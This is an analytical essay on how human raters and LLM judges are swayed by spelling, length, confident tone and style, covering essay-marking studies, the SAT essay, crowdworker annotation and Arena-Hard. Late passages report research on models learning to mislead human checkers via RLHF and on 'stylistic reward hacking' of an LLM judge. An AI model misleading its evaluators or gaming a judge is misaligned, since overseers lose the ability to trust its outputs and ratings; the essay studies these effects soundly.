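Lovorn and Rezaei (2011), in *Assessing the Assessment*, therefore tried the same essays and rubric on 55 new or trainee teachers who had just attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how to construct and use rubrics, including a part on common rater biases. Of the teachers, 28 marked the wrong essay and 27 marked the right one.

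| Item | Wrong essay | Right essay | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (25) | 21.79 | 19.81 | −1.98 |
| Understanding: argument (25) | 16.11 | 21.52 | +5.41 |
| Understanding: globalization (25) | 16.82 | 20.81 | +3.99 |
| Support and citation (15) | 3.86 | 13.74 | +9.88 |
| Mechanics (10) | 8.68 | 7.22 | −1.46 |
| Total (100) | 67.29 | 83.11 | +15.82 |

The right essay now scored almost 16 points higher than the wrong one. The marks also varied less from rater to rater, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for each essay instead of 15 or 16.

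The wrong essay's total barely changed. Trained raters took away almost 5 points for the missing citations but gave it about 5 more for organisation. Its marks for understanding fell by only 3 points across the two items, and neither fall was statistically significant, so it isn't clear that the workshop helped raters see that the essay had missed the question. Most of the change came from the right essay, which gained on every item.

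One of those gains is suspicious, because the mark for mechanics rose from 4.5 to 7.2 although the essay still had all its planted errors. Lovorn and Rezaei print every rater's scores, and 7 of the 27 raters gave it 10 out of 10 for mechanics, a score the rubric reserves for "nearly error-free" writing. Perhaps they had learned to disregard spelling, even on the item about spelling. Or the halo effect may have reversed, so that good content now raised the mark for mechanics. On the wrong essay, seven trained raters gave zero for citations, which Rezaei and Lovorn had thought ideal, but four still gave 10 points or more.

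It is also hard to know how much of the reversal was due to the workshop. There was no control group, so the trained teachers were compared with the earlier raters, including the 131 whom nobody described. The trained teachers used the rubric straight away, whereas the earlier raters had already given a mark without it. The trained teachers had also just spent two hours with researchers who had warned them about bias. Still, the reversal is too large to dismiss, and a randomised repeat with an untrained group would be cheap.

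Citations produced the biggest difference between the essays, which is consistent with the training having made raters pay closer attention to the rubric. A rater can tell that an essay has no references just by reading the level descriptions and checking the essay. One participant said afterwards that they would read each box on the rubric in future. Training of this kind can reduce inattention, but it doesn't teach raters anything new about globalization, and neither essay contained planted factual errors that would have tested that knowledge.

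Professional raters can give too much weight to first impressions. Gardiner slipped altered essays into a real scoring session of a statewide writing test in Georgia. Some had many errors in the first half and few in the second, and others the reverse. Raters rarely revised the impression the first half had given them. It is fair to penalise errors in a writing test, but their position shouldn't matter so much. If the same thing happened with the globalization essays, the misspelling "egzisted" hurt its essay more because it came early.

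Rezaei and Lovorn mention research by Lumley and McNamara suggesting that the effects of training might also fade soon after the session. The teachers in Rezaei and Lovorn's own study marked the essays before leaving the workshop.

### More specific descriptions and a warning

Raters in the first study complained that the rubric was too broad. Rezaei and Lovorn thought a more specific one might help, and cited Knoch (2009), in which raters agreed much more when the levels had more detailed descriptions. But raters can agree with each other even when the same spelling mistakes sway them all.

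Jansen and colleagues tested detailed descriptions in a better-controlled experiment. They took four essays by school students learning English and made two versions of each, one with about one spelling or punctuation error per hundred words and one with seven. Nothing else differed, so the results can't be due to fragments or stray lists, as they might be for the globalization essays. The raters, 51 trainee teachers, gave each essay an overall mark and then scored it on seven scales, each with four described levels.

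The extra errors lowered scores on every scale, including support of arguments and task completion, except the one for the introduction and conclusion. This is much stronger evidence of a halo effect than the globalization study provides, and the effect appeared despite the detailed descriptions.

Planted errors might still exaggerate the problem. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues avoided them by using 35 unaltered stories by sixth-graders learning English. They compared scores from 200 trainee teachers with those of expert raters on nine criteria, each with five described levels. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on scores for other criteria. The trainees' scores for communicative effect and both grammar criteria depended on other qualities of the text, not on the one being scored. More than three quarters of the trainees had never assessed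 an English text, so experienced teachers might do better.

Trüb and colleagues also describe spillover from content to language. In a study of older students' argumentative essays, the quality of the content affected scores for language and structure. The same may have happened with the seven trained teachers who found no fault with the spelling. Measuring the halo effect properly takes many texts and raters, so two essays about globalization can give only a weak indication of its size.

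A more direct remedy is to tell raters what to watch for. In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues warned some participants that spelling errors can distort their other scores, and those participants were less biased than the ones who received no warning. A short written warning is much cheaper than a workshop and seems to work better than detailed descriptions alone. But someone has to know in advance which feature will mislead the raters, and a rater who ignores the spelling still needs a way to tell whether the content is right.

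## The SAT essay, whose scoring guide set factual accuracy aside

The raters of the globalization essays had an exam question that listed the topics to cover. In 2005 the SAT, the American college entrance test, added an essay that gave graders much less to check answers against. Candidates had 25 minutes to respond to a broad question, such as whether success requires failure, and could use any examples, including personal experience.

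Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, who all worked for the College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT, describe the scoring in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (2007). Two trained readers each gave the essay one overall score from 1 to 6, for a total between 2 and 12. If they differed by more than a point, an expert reader decided. The College Board's guide named nine qualities: development of a point of view, logical presentation, clear reasoning, focus, appropriate evidence, coherence, organisation, precise language and engagement with the reader. None had points of its own, which left the weighting to each reader. Winerip (2005) reported in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, a New York Times column, that readers were told to read each essay once, in two to three minutes.

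The guide also told scorers that they were "scoring the writing, and not the correctness of facts". Writers could make factual errors that "do not affect the quality of their essays", such as dating the start of the American Revolution to 1842 or calling *Anna Karenina* an upbeat play by the French author Joseph Conrad. Of the four routes toward text-only criteria, this is the simplest, because the designers deliberately left out the grounded criterion, factual accuracy.

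### The case for ignoring wrong facts

According to Salon's *Testing, testing*, the College Board set factual accuracy aside because the essay tested writing, not knowledge of history, literature or science. A candidate who misremembers a date can still show an ability to argue well.

Checking facts would also have been impractical. *SAT Essay Scoring*, by the test-preparation company PrepScholar, attributes the rule to the readers' lack of time. A reader could not look up a battle and a novel in two or three minutes, and could not look up a personal anecdote at all. Readers could have penalised only the mistakes they recognised, so most would have deducted points for a wrong Civil War date but missed an error about an obscure treaty.

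But the list of qualities included "appropriate choices of evidence". A reader who has to accept every fact can still reward evidence for being specific and relevant, and an invented date looks as specific as a real one. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Winerip that he would advise candidates to write as much as possible and include lots of facts, "even if they're made up", though he taught his own students the opposite.

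Perelman later coached an 18-year-old who did something like this. The student's essay claimed that economic competition with Russia had prompted Roosevelt's New Deal, and it scored 5 out of 6, according to WORLD's *Writes of passage*. One coached essay can't show how common such scores were, but it suggests that readers followed the guide and set factual errors aside. They might have had grounds to penalize this one, though, since the guide excused only errors that didn't affect the essay's quality, and a false cause could count as bad reasoning.

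### Fifty-four sample essays

Perelman's better-known complaint was about length. He explained in a Connecticut Public radio interview, *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay*, that he went through some of the College Board's sample essays after a conference session in March 2005 and found he could score them before reading them. He counted their words and put the counts in a spreadsheet.

Over the next weeks Perelman studied every graded sample the College Board had made public: 15 in a booklet for high schools, 23 on its website and 16 that it used to train readers. The shortest essays, at about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, at about 400, scored 6. In between, length and score matched almost perfectly. He said anyone who graded the essays by length alone would be right over 90 percent of the time.

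Perelman also found factual errors in essays with top scores. One that received a 6 described the "firing of two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862". The bombardment took place in early 1861, lasted 33 hours and involved about 4,000 shot and shells. In *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, he also objected to a verbose essay with a 6, which concluded that ending secrecy might eliminate problems such as "internal division, but also possibly hate". Readers can notice the padding in that sentence without consulting a history book, which they might need to catch the Fort Sumter errors.

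Samples like these are bound to exaggerate the link between length and score. The College Board published them to illustrate the score levels, so they include many more 1s and 6s than an ordinary batch of essays. Whoever chose them probably also preferred clear cases, and a brilliant short essay is a confusing example of a 6. College Board officials told Winerip that the real correlation was weaker than Perelman claimed, but conceded that the released samples included no good short essays.

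### What ordinary essays showed

The College Board replied publicly that length and score should be related to some extent. Its vice president, Chiara Coletti, told Salon that some short essays accomplish an amazing amount but are rare.

Kobrin and colleagues then measured the relation between word count and score in 2,820 essays from the first three sittings of the test. The essays averaged 290 words. The correlation was .62, and length explained 39 percent of the variance in scores. One essay of 220 words scored 11 out of 12, and one of 329 words scored 12.

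These figures conflict less with Perelman's than the dispute suggests. Given a correlation of .62 and the standard deviations that Kobrin and colleagues report, expected length rises by about 60 words per point, from roughly 140 words for a score of 1 to 435 for a 6, which is close to the range Perelman saw. But the lengths of essays with the same score have a standard deviation of about 64 words, so many essays that scored 4 are longer than many that scored 5.

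The spread of scores accounts for much of the remaining difference. Real totals bunch around 7, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Samples spread evenly over the six levels would have a standard deviation of 3.4. The wider spread alone would raise the correlation from .62 to about .85, even if readers treated length the same way.

Perelman's 90 percent figure also doesn't hold for ordinary essays. If errors are roughly normally distributed, guesses based on length would fall within half a point of the two readers' average score about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for guessing 3.5 for every essay.

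Still, 39 percent is a lot for length, which wasn't among the nine qualities. The figure isn't an effective weight, since nobody scored length as a criterion, and longer essays may have been better in ways that readers were right to reward.

### Length as a sign of development

Kobrin and colleagues make this defence. A writer needs a certain number of words to develop a point of view, and the guide asked readers to reward development. It's hard to see how a 100-word essay could state a position, support it with two examples and deal with an objection, so at least part of the correlation is legitimate.

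One of their results fits this explanation less well. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4, compared with 5.3 for those that didn't. After the researchers adjusted for word count, the averages still differed, at 7.2 and 6.5. Large handwriting can push an essay onto the second page without adding to its argument, so readers may have responded to how long an essay looked. The effect is small, adding about 1.5 percentage points to the variance explained. It might also arise because very short essays score even worse than a straight line through the data would predict.

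Perelman's later book chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, compares tests with different time limits. Length shared 40 to 60 percent of the variance with scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and 10 percent or less when they had 72 hours. Perelman concludes that length dominates when people write in a hurry about something they may never have considered.

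That seems right as a description, but it doesn't show that the readers were biased. Longer assignments usually come with a word limit, which leaves little variation in length to explain the scores. A defender of the SAT essay could also have predicted this pattern, because a fluent writer gets more of an argument onto the page in 25 minutes than a hesitant one does, while both can finish in three days.

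Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They analysed 2,389 essays that students in Germany and Switzerland had written in English in 30 minutes, with scores from trained raters. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38 percent of the variance in scores, and length explained another 24 percent. Some of that 24 percent may reflect writing skill rather than a bonus for length itself, because the proficiency measure consisted of grades, reading, listening and the students' confidence in their writing, with no separate writing test.

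In an experiment by Fleckenstein and colleagues, 84 trainee teachers rated essays of different lengths that expert raters had scored equally. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.1 and the long ones 2.7, and were hardest on long essays of low quality. Either the trainees undervalued length or the experts had overvalued it. If the experts gave a bonus for length, a long essay they scored 2 must have been worse in other ways than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark it down. The researchers think it implausible that beginners were less biased than experts, but the experiment can't rule out that possibility.

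Kobrin and colleagues suggest a better test, which their published data can't replace, in which essays on the same topic use the same examples and differ only in length. Candidates were also already reacting to the finding about length. A student in Oregon told Salon that she and her friends had heard about Perelman's figures on the way to the May 2005 SAT, "so we all tried to write as much as possible". If many candidates pad their essays, length becomes a less reliable sign of development.

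### A source text and separate scores

In 2016 the College Board introduced a redesigned essay, in which students read a passage and analyse how its author builds an argument. Two scorers rate each response from 1 to 4 for reading, analysis and writing, and the College Board reports the three results separately, each on a scale from 2 to 8.

This made factual accuracy count again, in a limited way. The College Board's *SAT Essay Rubric and Sample Essays* requires a response with the top reading score to be "free of errors of fact or interpretation with regard to the text", and one at the next level down to be free of substantive errors. Scorers can apply this criterion because they have the same passage as the student. Perelman had proposed something similar in his 2005 radio interview, saying he would give students readings in advance so that they had information to use.

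The criterion covers only what the passage says. In one sample passage, Paul Bogard argues for preserving natural darkness and links darkness to a hormone that protects against certain cancers. A student who reports his argument accurately would lose no points if Bogard were wrong about the hormone.

Separate scores also keep elegant prose from making up for a misreading, as it could in a combined total. They don't prevent the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one dimension influences the scores on the others. The guide's examples did little to help teachers keep the dimensions apart, since one sample essay scored 4 on every dimension, another 3 and a third 2.

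In January 2021, the College Board announced that it would withdraw the redesigned essay after June, except in certain states that use the SAT to hold schools accountable, such as Delaware and Oklahoma (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The College Board's *An Update on Reducing and Simplifying Demands on Students* said the essay was being withdrawn because students had other ways to demonstrate essay writing, and didn't mention problems with the scoring. Some state testing still includes a 50-minute essay, according to the College Board's *2025-26 SAT School Day Student Guide* (2026).

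### Sixteen criteria for Korean essays

A single overall score, like that of the 2005 essay, doesn't show which qualities earned it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) could break a total score down by criterion. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. Students wrote six of the essays, and four large language models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other 24.

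| Criteria (maximum points) | Students | Language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.3 | 10.0 | +4.7 |
| Suitable register (5) | 1.4 | 4.9 | +3.5 |
| Evidence, three criteria (15) | 6.9 | 12.2 | +5.2 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.9 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.4 | 1.4 | −3.1 |
| Creative wording (10) | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Other eight criteria (45) | 30.1 | 40.0 | +9.9 |
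| Total (100) | 53.4 | 71.8 | +18.4 |

The language models received the maximum rating for spelling all 72 times, so spelling did not distinguish one model from another. They also received the maximum in 70 of 72 ratings for register, meaning a style formal enough for the genre. These two criteria carried 15 percent of the points but produced 45 percent of the gap. The scales sharpened the contrast, since an essay scored 10 for spelling if fewer than 1 percent of its words had errors and 0 if at least 3 percent did.

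The models led on content as well as expression, so the rubric's weighting explains little of their lead. The rubric gives half its points to expression, while the national framework that inspired it gives expression only 10 of 45. If content had carried all the points, the models would have led by about 15 out of 100, compared with 17 if expression had carried them all.

Like the SAT guide, the content criteria don't cover whether evidence is true. Three of them cover whether it is appropriate, sufficient and deep. A reader might decide that false evidence is inappropriate, but the printed levels don't require this, so an essay with an invented statistic could earn full marks.

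The readers disagreed most about creativity and natural phrasing, where the students tended to do better. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, single readers' scores reached .61 for the total but only .09 for natural phrasing and less than .2 for either kind of creativity. One reader gave every model a higher average for phrasing than they gave the students, while another gave the students 4.2 out of 5 and no model more than 0.8.

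All these averages are shaky because there were only six student essays. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from language models, and they recorded a guess about each essay's author while scoring it. Some of the disagreement about natural phrasing may therefore come from disagreement about which essays a machine had written.

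## Crowdworkers marking errors in chatbot answers

Companies that build chatbots often get their ratings from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Unlike the Korean readers, who were studying the language they marked, crowdworkers rate answers on whatever subject comes up. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what such ratings capture. The chatbots in the study are long out of date, so it is now mainly of interest for how people mark.

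Native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether each text had each of ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's limits, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the material in the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

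### Which errors lowered the overall score

Hosking and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten types lowered it. Refusal lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. They conclude that a single overall score is likely to hide failures of accuracy.

Nobody had given these raters nominal weights, so the scores underweight factuality only by the researchers' own standard. Penalising a refusal heavily is also reasonable, since it leaves the user with nothing, while a factual error may be one wrong detail in a useful answer. The regression weights are also per error, and the crowd marked factual errors in 6.0 percent of texts and refusals in 1.9 percent, so the effective weights of the two were probably closer than their regression weights.

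We can conclude very little from the four error types with no weight, because each occurred in less than 1 percent of the texts. Lasso regression, the method used, shrinks every weight and sets the small ones to zero. In its usual form, with the penalty the researchers chose and error types that don't correlate, an error found in 1 percent of texts would have to lower the score by about one point to get any weight. The same penalty reduces the weight for refusal by roughly 0.5 points and the weight for factuality by 0.2, so it can't explain why refusal got the largest weight.

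Annotators agreed least on factuality, scoring 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusal. The researchers call these good scores, but AC1 can be high when most marks are "no error", even if annotators disagree about where the errors are. Unless they agreed less than chance would predict, a score of 0.64 means that individual annotators marked factual errors in at least 16 percent of texts. The combined figure is only 6 percent because the researchers took the majority view of four annotators. Four people who each marked 16 percent of texts at random would have produced almost the same combined figure. The annotators may therefore have agreed very little about which texts were wrong, and anyone who looked up a fact and found it false could have been outvoted by three people who hadn't checked.

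The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 for each pair of texts, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker had less than three minutes to read a request and two responses and check both responses for every type of error.

### The right answer to a different question

To check that annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators rated these mismatched responses below the other response in the pair more than 97 percent of the time.

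The mismatch should have lowered the marks for relevance but not for factuality, because annotators had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They nevertheless marked more factual errors in the mismatched responses. The researchers suspect that people form an overall opinion early and let it influence each mark, which is the halo effect seen in essay marking.

Some of those factuality marks may be defensible. If a description of a phone appears under the specification of a kettle, "it has a 12-megapixel camera" is false of the kettle. But annotators also marked more self-contradictions, and whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request above it. The contradiction result is therefore better evidence of a halo effect than the factuality result.

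Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse. Annotators can see whether a list repeats an item, so they probably rely less on a general impression to decide.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of the responses by adding a hidden instruction that told the model to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. They then marked errors in about 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5 to 24 percent of responses.

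| Tone | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowd | Misrepresents request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers' marks would conclude that a confident tone makes a model more accurate.

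For the errors in the last two columns, annotators had the request in front of them, so they could have compared a summary with its article without searching for anything. They still missed most of these errors, and missed more when the tone was assertive, so lack of evidence can't fully explain the misses. Comparing a summary with an article line by line takes effort, and a confident summary probably makes that effort seem unnecessary.

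The researchers' sample was small, so it isn't clear that tone changed the true error rate. Their percentages correspond to 12 factual errors in 59 ordinary responses, 14 in 57 assertive ones and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The evidence that tone biased the crowdworkers is somewhat stronger. They underestimated the error rate by 22 percentage points for assertive responses and 5 points for cautious ones, a difference of 17 points with a standard error of roughly 8.

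The people who set the standard had also written the hidden instructions and knew what they expected to find. They could hardly have marked the responses blind, since the tone was visible in every one. They were experts only in that they were more careful, and the paper puts the word in quotation marks. Part of the gap may also come from the majority vote, which discards errors that only one annotator noticed, but the vote alone doesn't explain why the gap grew with the assertive tone.

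Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Not all of this is bias, since a cautious answer can also be less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

The first experiment suggests that factual errors carry little weight in overall scores. The second suggests that the factuality marks are unreliable, which weakens the first claim because the regression used marks of the same kind. Suppose that 20 of 100 responses contain a factual error, that each error lowers the overall score by one point, and that crowdworkers mark 4 responses as wrong. If all 4 marks are right, the regression will show a drop of 0.83 points. If 2 of them are false alarms, it will show a drop of only 0.31. A low weight for factuality could therefore mean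 that raters don't much mind errors, or that the error marks were on the wrong responses. Regressing the overall scores on careful fact-checks would help distinguish these explanations.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Current ones are more accurate, but their remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that people checking a model's programs misjudged 31.3 percent of them before the model had this training and 45.7 percent after.

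### Planted errors and separate ratings

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in chatbot answers so that nobody had to find them first. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some had one or several factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each type had a version of about 100 words and another of about 50.

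Judges saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 people whom the paper calls experts because they had a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and language models including GPT-4. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

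Crowdworkers gave long answers with several major errors a rating of 1025 and short correct answers 970. Some of those errors were absurd. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Graders could doubt this advice without looking anything up, so the ratings probably reflect inattention more than a lack of evidence. The only safeguard during the task was a 20-second wait before submitting, whereas the earlier study included mismatched responses, which showed that its annotators were reading.

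Wu and Aji argue that a single verdict hides how judges trade off different qualities, and propose collecting separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table shows their Elo ratings as the share of comparisons that a short correct answer would be expected to win, counting a tie as half a win.

| Short correct answer against | Question | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
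| Short answer, several major errors | Which is better? | 55% | 76% | 90% |
| Short answer, several major errors | Which is more accurate? | 51% | 81% | 91% |
| Long answer, several minor errors | Which is better? | 41% | 51% | 35% |
| Long answer, several minor errors | Which is more accurate? | 40% | 49% | 72% |

Separate ratings helped GPT-4 greatly in the comparison with longer answers. It could evidently detect many of the errors, but its overall verdict had given more weight to length. GPT-4 had also written the wrong answers, which may have made it unusually good at judging them. The experts' judgments changed little, though this result is based on only 200 comparisons.

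The new question made no useful difference for the crowd, and Wu and Aji report no significant improvement in the version they published in 2025. Even when asked only about accuracy, crowdworkers favoured a long answer with several errors over a short one with none. Separate ratings let whoever uses the scores decide how much accuracy should count, but they can't add information that the accuracy rating lacks. Even if accuracy had all the weight, the crowd would choose a correct short answer over a badly wrong one of the same length only 51 percent of the time.

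Asking about particular errors affects how people judge the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from annotators who had just gone through the list of errors and from people who hadn't seen it. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. A list can make people give factuality more weight, but they judge factuality by the errors they believe they have found.

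### Correctness scores that follow helpfulness

More careful data collection doesn't necessarily separate the criteria either. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes 21,362 chatbot responses that NVIDIA released for training models to predict human ratings. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Reviewers checked the scores, and the team discarded about half of all annotations to improve agreement.

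In the finished data, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943, so either score accounts for 89 percent of the variance in the other. Wang and colleagues think the correlation is probably this high because almost all the responses were coherent, so factual accuracy mattered more to their helpfulness.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, interpret the same pattern in the opposite direction, suggesting that the correctness label partly records how helpful the response seemed. They found a correlation of 0.94 in a sample of 90 responses. They also gave several automated judges a version of the HelpSteer2 criteria. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges agreed with the human labels at 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity, but only at 0.16 to 0.30 for correctness.

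The correlation alone doesn't show the direction of influence, and low agreement could also mean that the judges were bad at checking facts. Better evidence comes from Decider, a Perplexity model whose training data included HelpSteer2's labels, which agreed with the correctness labels at 0.49. This suggests the labels follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples but not from the wording of the criterion, although some of the same responses may also have been in Decider's training data.

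Part of the overlap comes from the guidelines, which define helpfulness as overall quality and combine correctness with completeness. A response therefore earns the top mark for correctness only if it also does everything the user asked. A reply that correctly explains what causes type 1 diabetes but ignores a question about treatment should lose marks on both scales. There is no halo effect across all the scales, since coherence correlates with helpfulness at only 0.50 and verbosity at 0.06. But whatever the cause of the overlap, someone who trains a model on the correctness scores will mostly be training it on helpfulness again.

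Annotators could tick separate boxes for incorrect and missing information, and could say they were unsure when they couldn't verify an important fact. Comparing those boxes with the helpfulness scores would be a better test than the combined scale.

In a follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators explained in writing why they preferred one response. Only 5.9 percent of the explanations mentioned style, which suggests that the instruction to focus on substance had some effect. But these explanations are weak evidence about the halo effect, because an annotator swayed by confident prose will usually believe the answer is right and give that as the reason.

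Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem with answers to questions from Reddit. Raters gave 50 of the 120 answers the top mark for factuality, including one that said an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three raters called that answer entirely accurate. Every automated judge gave it a lower mark, and the language models among them identified the false claim.

### Time, search tools and expertise

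People do better when they have one fact to check and time to check it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked Prolific workers to use online research to judge single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. The workers' verdicts matched those of trained fact-checkers 75.1 percent of the time, at about 25 sentences an hour. In a later round, agreement rose to 82.7 percent while the pace fell to about 13 an hour. The workers also had more practice by then, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra time.

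The workers' task was easier because they did not also have to score tone or completeness, yet about one verdict in six was wrong. On the hardest sentences, accuracy was 67.3 percent. Offering double pay for getting at least 80 percent right raised it only to 68.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing workers search results and relevant quotations raised it to 73.3 percent. When Jain and colleagues added an AI system's reasoning and verdicts, workers too often followed the AI when it was wrong, and the overall benefit disappeared. The quotations had also stopped helping by the later round, perhaps because practised workers could find the evidence themselves.

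The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) verified every claim from scratch and recorded the passage that settled it, at about $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking an answer with ten claims would cost $75, whereas crowdworkers in 2023 received £0.30 per response for checking all types of error. When two more annotators were given 50 of the claims with the recorded passages, all three sets of labels agreed on 94 percent. This shows that people judge a claim consistently once somebody has found the evidence, but not that they would have found the same evidence themselves.

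Subject knowledge can replace some of that searching, but it doesn't guarantee that a rubric will work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess work on 30 legal tasks. A language model had written each piece at one of three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored some pieces with detailed rubrics written by other legal experts and compared others in pairs. The correlation between the resulting order and the intended one, averaged across tasks, was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics. Scoring with the rubrics also took more than twice as long.

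The contrast is smaller for individual judgements. Lawyers favoured the better piece in 66.9 percent of single comparisons, and their rubric scores favoured it 54.2 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues also created the quality levels by changing the instructions to the model, not by planting legal errors, so the lawyers may have been responding to structure or judgement more than to accuracy. The rubrics might not have covered what differed between the levels, in which case legal knowledge couldn't have made up for the omission.

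Expertise also matters for qualities that seem to need no checking. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. The experts had learned to distinguish real support from a warm tone.

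## A chatbot benchmark in which a language model judged five criteria

Arena-Hard-Auto is a popular benchmark that compares chatbots using an LLM judge instead of human graders. Li, Chiang and colleagues describe it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They started with 200,000 questions that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and selected 500 that a language model had rated as demanding. Most of these are technical problems.

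For each question, the judge is given an answer from the chatbot under test and one from a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. It writes its own answer, compares the other two with it and picks one of five verdicts, which range from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. It then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, in case the order affects its verdict. The resulting 1,000 verdicts go into a Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Elo ratings and estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses. The final score is the chatbot's estimated win rate against the baseline. Testing one chatbot cost about $20, and the ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of .93 with the ranking from human votes.

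The benchmark is still in use. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running LLM judges, supports both the original and version 2.0. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that version 2.0 has 500 hard questions and 250 creative-writing questions.

The original prompt tells the judge to correct mistakes and to consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative. It doesn't weight these qualities, and the score depends only on the overall verdict, so a developer whose chatbot wins can't tell which qualities led to the win.

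### Asking the judge for its reasons

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the prompt so that the judge also gave a verdict on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Correctness | True information, no typos or misleading generalisations, and every instruction followed, including those about style and format |
| Completeness | Everything the intended audience needs to understand the answer |
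| Safety | A reply only to the safe parts of a request that could break the law or cause harm |
| Conciseness | No rambling or unnecessary detail |
| Style | Varied wording, creativity and a friendly tone, without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries |

The judge gave a short reason and a verdict for each criterion, then an overall verdict in the same reply. The new prompt instructed it to use only these criteria, not to mix them and not to favour longer answers, but still gave no weights. The judge was also instructed not to write its own answer first. Writing one might have helped it notice errors, although the researchers found in a separate test that dropping this step had very little effect on the scores.

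The judges using this prompt were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Feuer and colleagues then correlated the chatbots' scores on each criterion with their overall scores. Averaged over the four judges, the correlation was .999 for style, .963 for completeness, .881 for correctness, .727 for safety and .114 for conciseness.

Feuer and colleagues concluded that a judge given no instructions about weights implicitly favours style and completeness, rather than treating the criteria equally as they had expected. This preference would explain why a small model with eight billion parameters outranked GPT-4. The small model had learned to give wordy, didactic and blandly polite answers to everything, which the researchers call "stylistic reward hacking".

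### Why the correlations are not weights

The benchmark tested about twelve chatbots, judging by the list in the researchers' follow-up paper, and they varied widely in ability. Most were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The others included several GPT models and OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022 that had no training as a chatbot. Almost any two measures of quality will correlate in such a group, because OPT-125m will do badly on nearly everything and GPT-4 will do well. With so few chatbots, a correlation of .88 is also compatible with a true value from about .6 to .97. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between correctness and style, though, because a correlation of .999 has a small margin of error even with twelve chatbots.

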